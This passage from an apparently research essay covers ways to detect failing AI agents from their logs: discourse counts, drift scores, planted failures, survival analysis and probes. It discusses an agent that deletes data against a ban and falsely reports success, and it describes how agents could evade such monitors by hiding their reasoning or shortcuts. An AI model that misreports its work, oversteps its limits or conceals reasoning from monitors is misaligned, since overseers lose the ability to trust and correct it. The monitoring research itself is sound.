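The original log has an unrequested purpose (making server B fast), an open question (whether anybody checked the customer table), and a contradiction (between the lost rows and the claim of success). The unrequested purpose would not count if the slow server had prevented the check.

The false report gets a perfect score, so the program would need the tool results as well as the report's words. Those results would contain a command that deleted rows and no result from a check. The program would then count the two false statements as wrong entity states.

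It seems better to report the counts separately, with the log lines that produced them. Adding them together would hide which fault had occurred, and dividing them by length would give the same number of faults a lower score in a longer log, as happens with error density in stories.

### The Intent Drift Score

The existing measure closest in name is the Intent Drift Score. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, introduced it to detect conversations that drift from what the user wants even though each step looks correct. The score combines signals about meaning, structure and time, and its computing time grows linearly with the length of the text.

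According to its abstract, the score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings. This would be impressive if it held up, but the abstract doesn't report the number of conversations, the number of raters, or how well the raters agreed with each other. It compares the score with "graph-based diagnostics" and with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words that a text shares with a reference text and were never meant to detect drift. An LLM judge that has the user's original request would be much harder to beat.

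The score is also "prefix-monotone", which presumably means that it never falls as a conversation gets longer. A count of messages has the same property. If people tend to notice more drift in longer conversations, any score that rises with length will correlate with their ratings, perhaps strongly, even if it measures only length.

A score that never falls can't show a recovery. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence from a goal levelled off in short conversations, and the portfolio-based drift score can return to zero when an agent sells the stocks it shouldn't hold. Such a score might still be useful as a record of the worst drift so far, but it wouldn't show whether the agent is on task now.

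### A fair comparison

A discourse measure that rises with log length could seem to predict failure when it only detects difficult tasks, because harder tasks produce both longer logs and more failures. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 logs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed logs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But among agents attempting the same task, the successful ones took more steps on average, 44.0 compared with 39.6.

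Comparing different agents on one task creates another problem, because the better agents may just have a different writing style. The best data would be repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task, with some successes and some failures. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses sets of attempts like these to estimate whether an attempt in progress will succeed. A test of the four counts could compare successful and failed logs of similar length within each set, though matching by length would hide any real effect that works by making logs longer.

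Researchers should also plant failures in some logs, so that they know what went wrong and where. They should pair each failure with a harmless edit, because a measure that reacts to any edit would otherwise look accurate.

| Planted failure | Count that should rise | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A summary gives an old value as current | Wrong entity states | The summary gives the old value and says that it has changed |
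| The agent starts an unrequested clean-up | Purposes that serve no instruction | The user requests the clean-up |
| A required check and its result are missing | Open questions | The log reports the check in different words |
| The agent breaks a ban and claims success | Uncorrected contradictions | The user lifts the ban first |

The four counts would have to beat at least three alternatives. The simplest is the length of the log. The second is an LLM judge that uses the same model and reads the same text but gets no instructions about discourse. The third is a goal reminder check, in which a judge compares the original instructions with the latest part of the log and decides whether the agent is still following them. If this check works as well as the four counts, most of the counts' benefit comes from rereading the instructions, and a developer doesn't need the theory.

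Developers with access to a model's activations can also use probes to predict failure. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that linear probes on a Qwen2.5-7B agent predicted failure in simulated household tasks three steps ahead, with an AUC of 0.989. The AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer after the researchers removed information about how many steps had passed. A text-based measure would have difficulty matching these results, but it would also work for models whose activations are private.

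The counts are useful to the extent that they add to the alternatives. Researchers could fit one model that predicts failure from length, the judge's rating and the reminder check, and another that also uses the counts, then compare the two on new tasks. Suppose the counts alone have an AUC of 0.75, but the other predictors have an AUC of 0.80 with or without them. The counts would carry information about failure, but a developer who already has the other predictors would gain nothing from them. This test needs many logs, and Pandya and colleagues judged that their 44 were too few.

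A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. In the failed logs where their judge found a conflict, the first one appeared a median of 84% of the way through, with nine reasoning steps left. For an agent that can do permanent damage, it is better to measure whether the warning comes before the damage. In the example log, the contradiction and the open question appear only in U6, after the rows have been deleted. The unrequested purpose becomes clear with the clean-up command, so a monitor could prevent the loss only if it read that command before the program ran it.

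### Analysing the time to first failure

To measure how early a warning comes, researchers have to decide when an agent first failed. *AgentRx* (2026) uses the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. This definition excludes mistakes that the agent soon corrects, but people can identify that failure only after reading the rest of the log.

Some agents never fail, and their logs end at different times. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients leave a study, and survival analysis is their standard solution. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the probability of getting past step *t* without a failure:

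*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all steps *i* up to *t*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of logs still running without a failure just before step *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the number that first fail at that step. Suppose that, of ten logs, two fail at step 100, three end without a failure soon afterwards, and one fails at step 200.

| Step | Logs still running without a failure | First failures | Estimated survival |
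|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 × 4/5 = 0.64 |

Seven of the ten logs contained no failure, but three of those were too short to show whether one would have occurred by step 200. The 64% estimate allows for this. The area under the survival curve gives the average number of steps without a failure, which is 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.8, or 180 of the first 200.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied this method to 84,540 runs of a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat one marshmallow and stop, or wait. Agents that waited until the end got two. About one in six runs ended early.

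The survival curves showed differences between models that do not appear in a final success rate. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and steady risk, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was most likely to give in at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had both an early and a late period of risk. A developer might therefore monitor these models at different points.

Bogdanov and colleagues then estimated what affects the risk at each step:

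log[*h*ᵢ(*t*) / (1 − *h*ᵢ(*t*))] = *α*ₜ + *X*ᵢ*β*

The hazard *h*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* eats the marshmallow at step *t* if it has waited until then. The term *α*ₜ is the baseline risk at that step, and *X*ᵢ describes the agent and its situation. Giving the agent a child's role instead of an adult's multiplied the odds of eating by 8.65. Letting it see what other agents did made no significant difference.

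Researchers could test a discourse measure by adding the four counts to *X*. They should include only counts from before step *t*, because otherwise the failure would raise the counts meant to predict it.

Real tasks would complicate the analysis because a log usually ends when the agent finishes the job, whereas every marshmallow run had the same limit of 20 steps. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that logs that end early would have had the same risk as those that continue. This is doubtful if the shorter logs came from easier tasks, which is another reason to compare attempts at the same task.

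The experiment is more useful as a model for the method than as an example of the failures a measure should detect. The rules let agents eat the marshmallow at any time, so eating it broke no instruction. Contradictions in the agents' explanations were also rare. Using a simple rule, the researchers searched for statements in favour of both waiting and eating, and found them in 0.8% of early failures and 2.8% of late ones. They analysed explanations only from agents that gave in, so these figures can't show whether contradictions predict failure. The figures suggest that a count of contradictions within short explanations would usually be zero.

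### Missing words and misleading words

A measure based on an agent's written reasoning can't be used when the log contains none. Of the 43 logs by Gemma, 13 had no recorded reasoning for Pandya and colleagues' judge to assess. Among the Qwen logs with the least reasoning, those with a reported conflict failed less often than the others. Counts based on tool results would still work for these agents, but the purpose of a command is harder to infer when the agent doesn't explain it.

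Changing an agent's wording may not be enough to avoid detection. When a language model rewrote the reasoning in eight logs to soften words such as "contradicts", the judge still found a conflict in all eight. But the same model did the rewriting and the judging. The rewritten text also still described the conflict, and an agent that left it out would have avoided detection.

Training could encourage this. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

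An agent trained to lower the four counts could learn to check its work and obey its instructions. It could also learn to write the false report in the example, which takes one sentence and scores just as well if the program reads only the agent's words. A program that also uses tool results is harder to fool, but an agent might still describe an unrequested job as preparation for a requested one. Developers who want the counts to stay informative should therefore keep them out of training and regularly compare them with the actual state of the files and databases.
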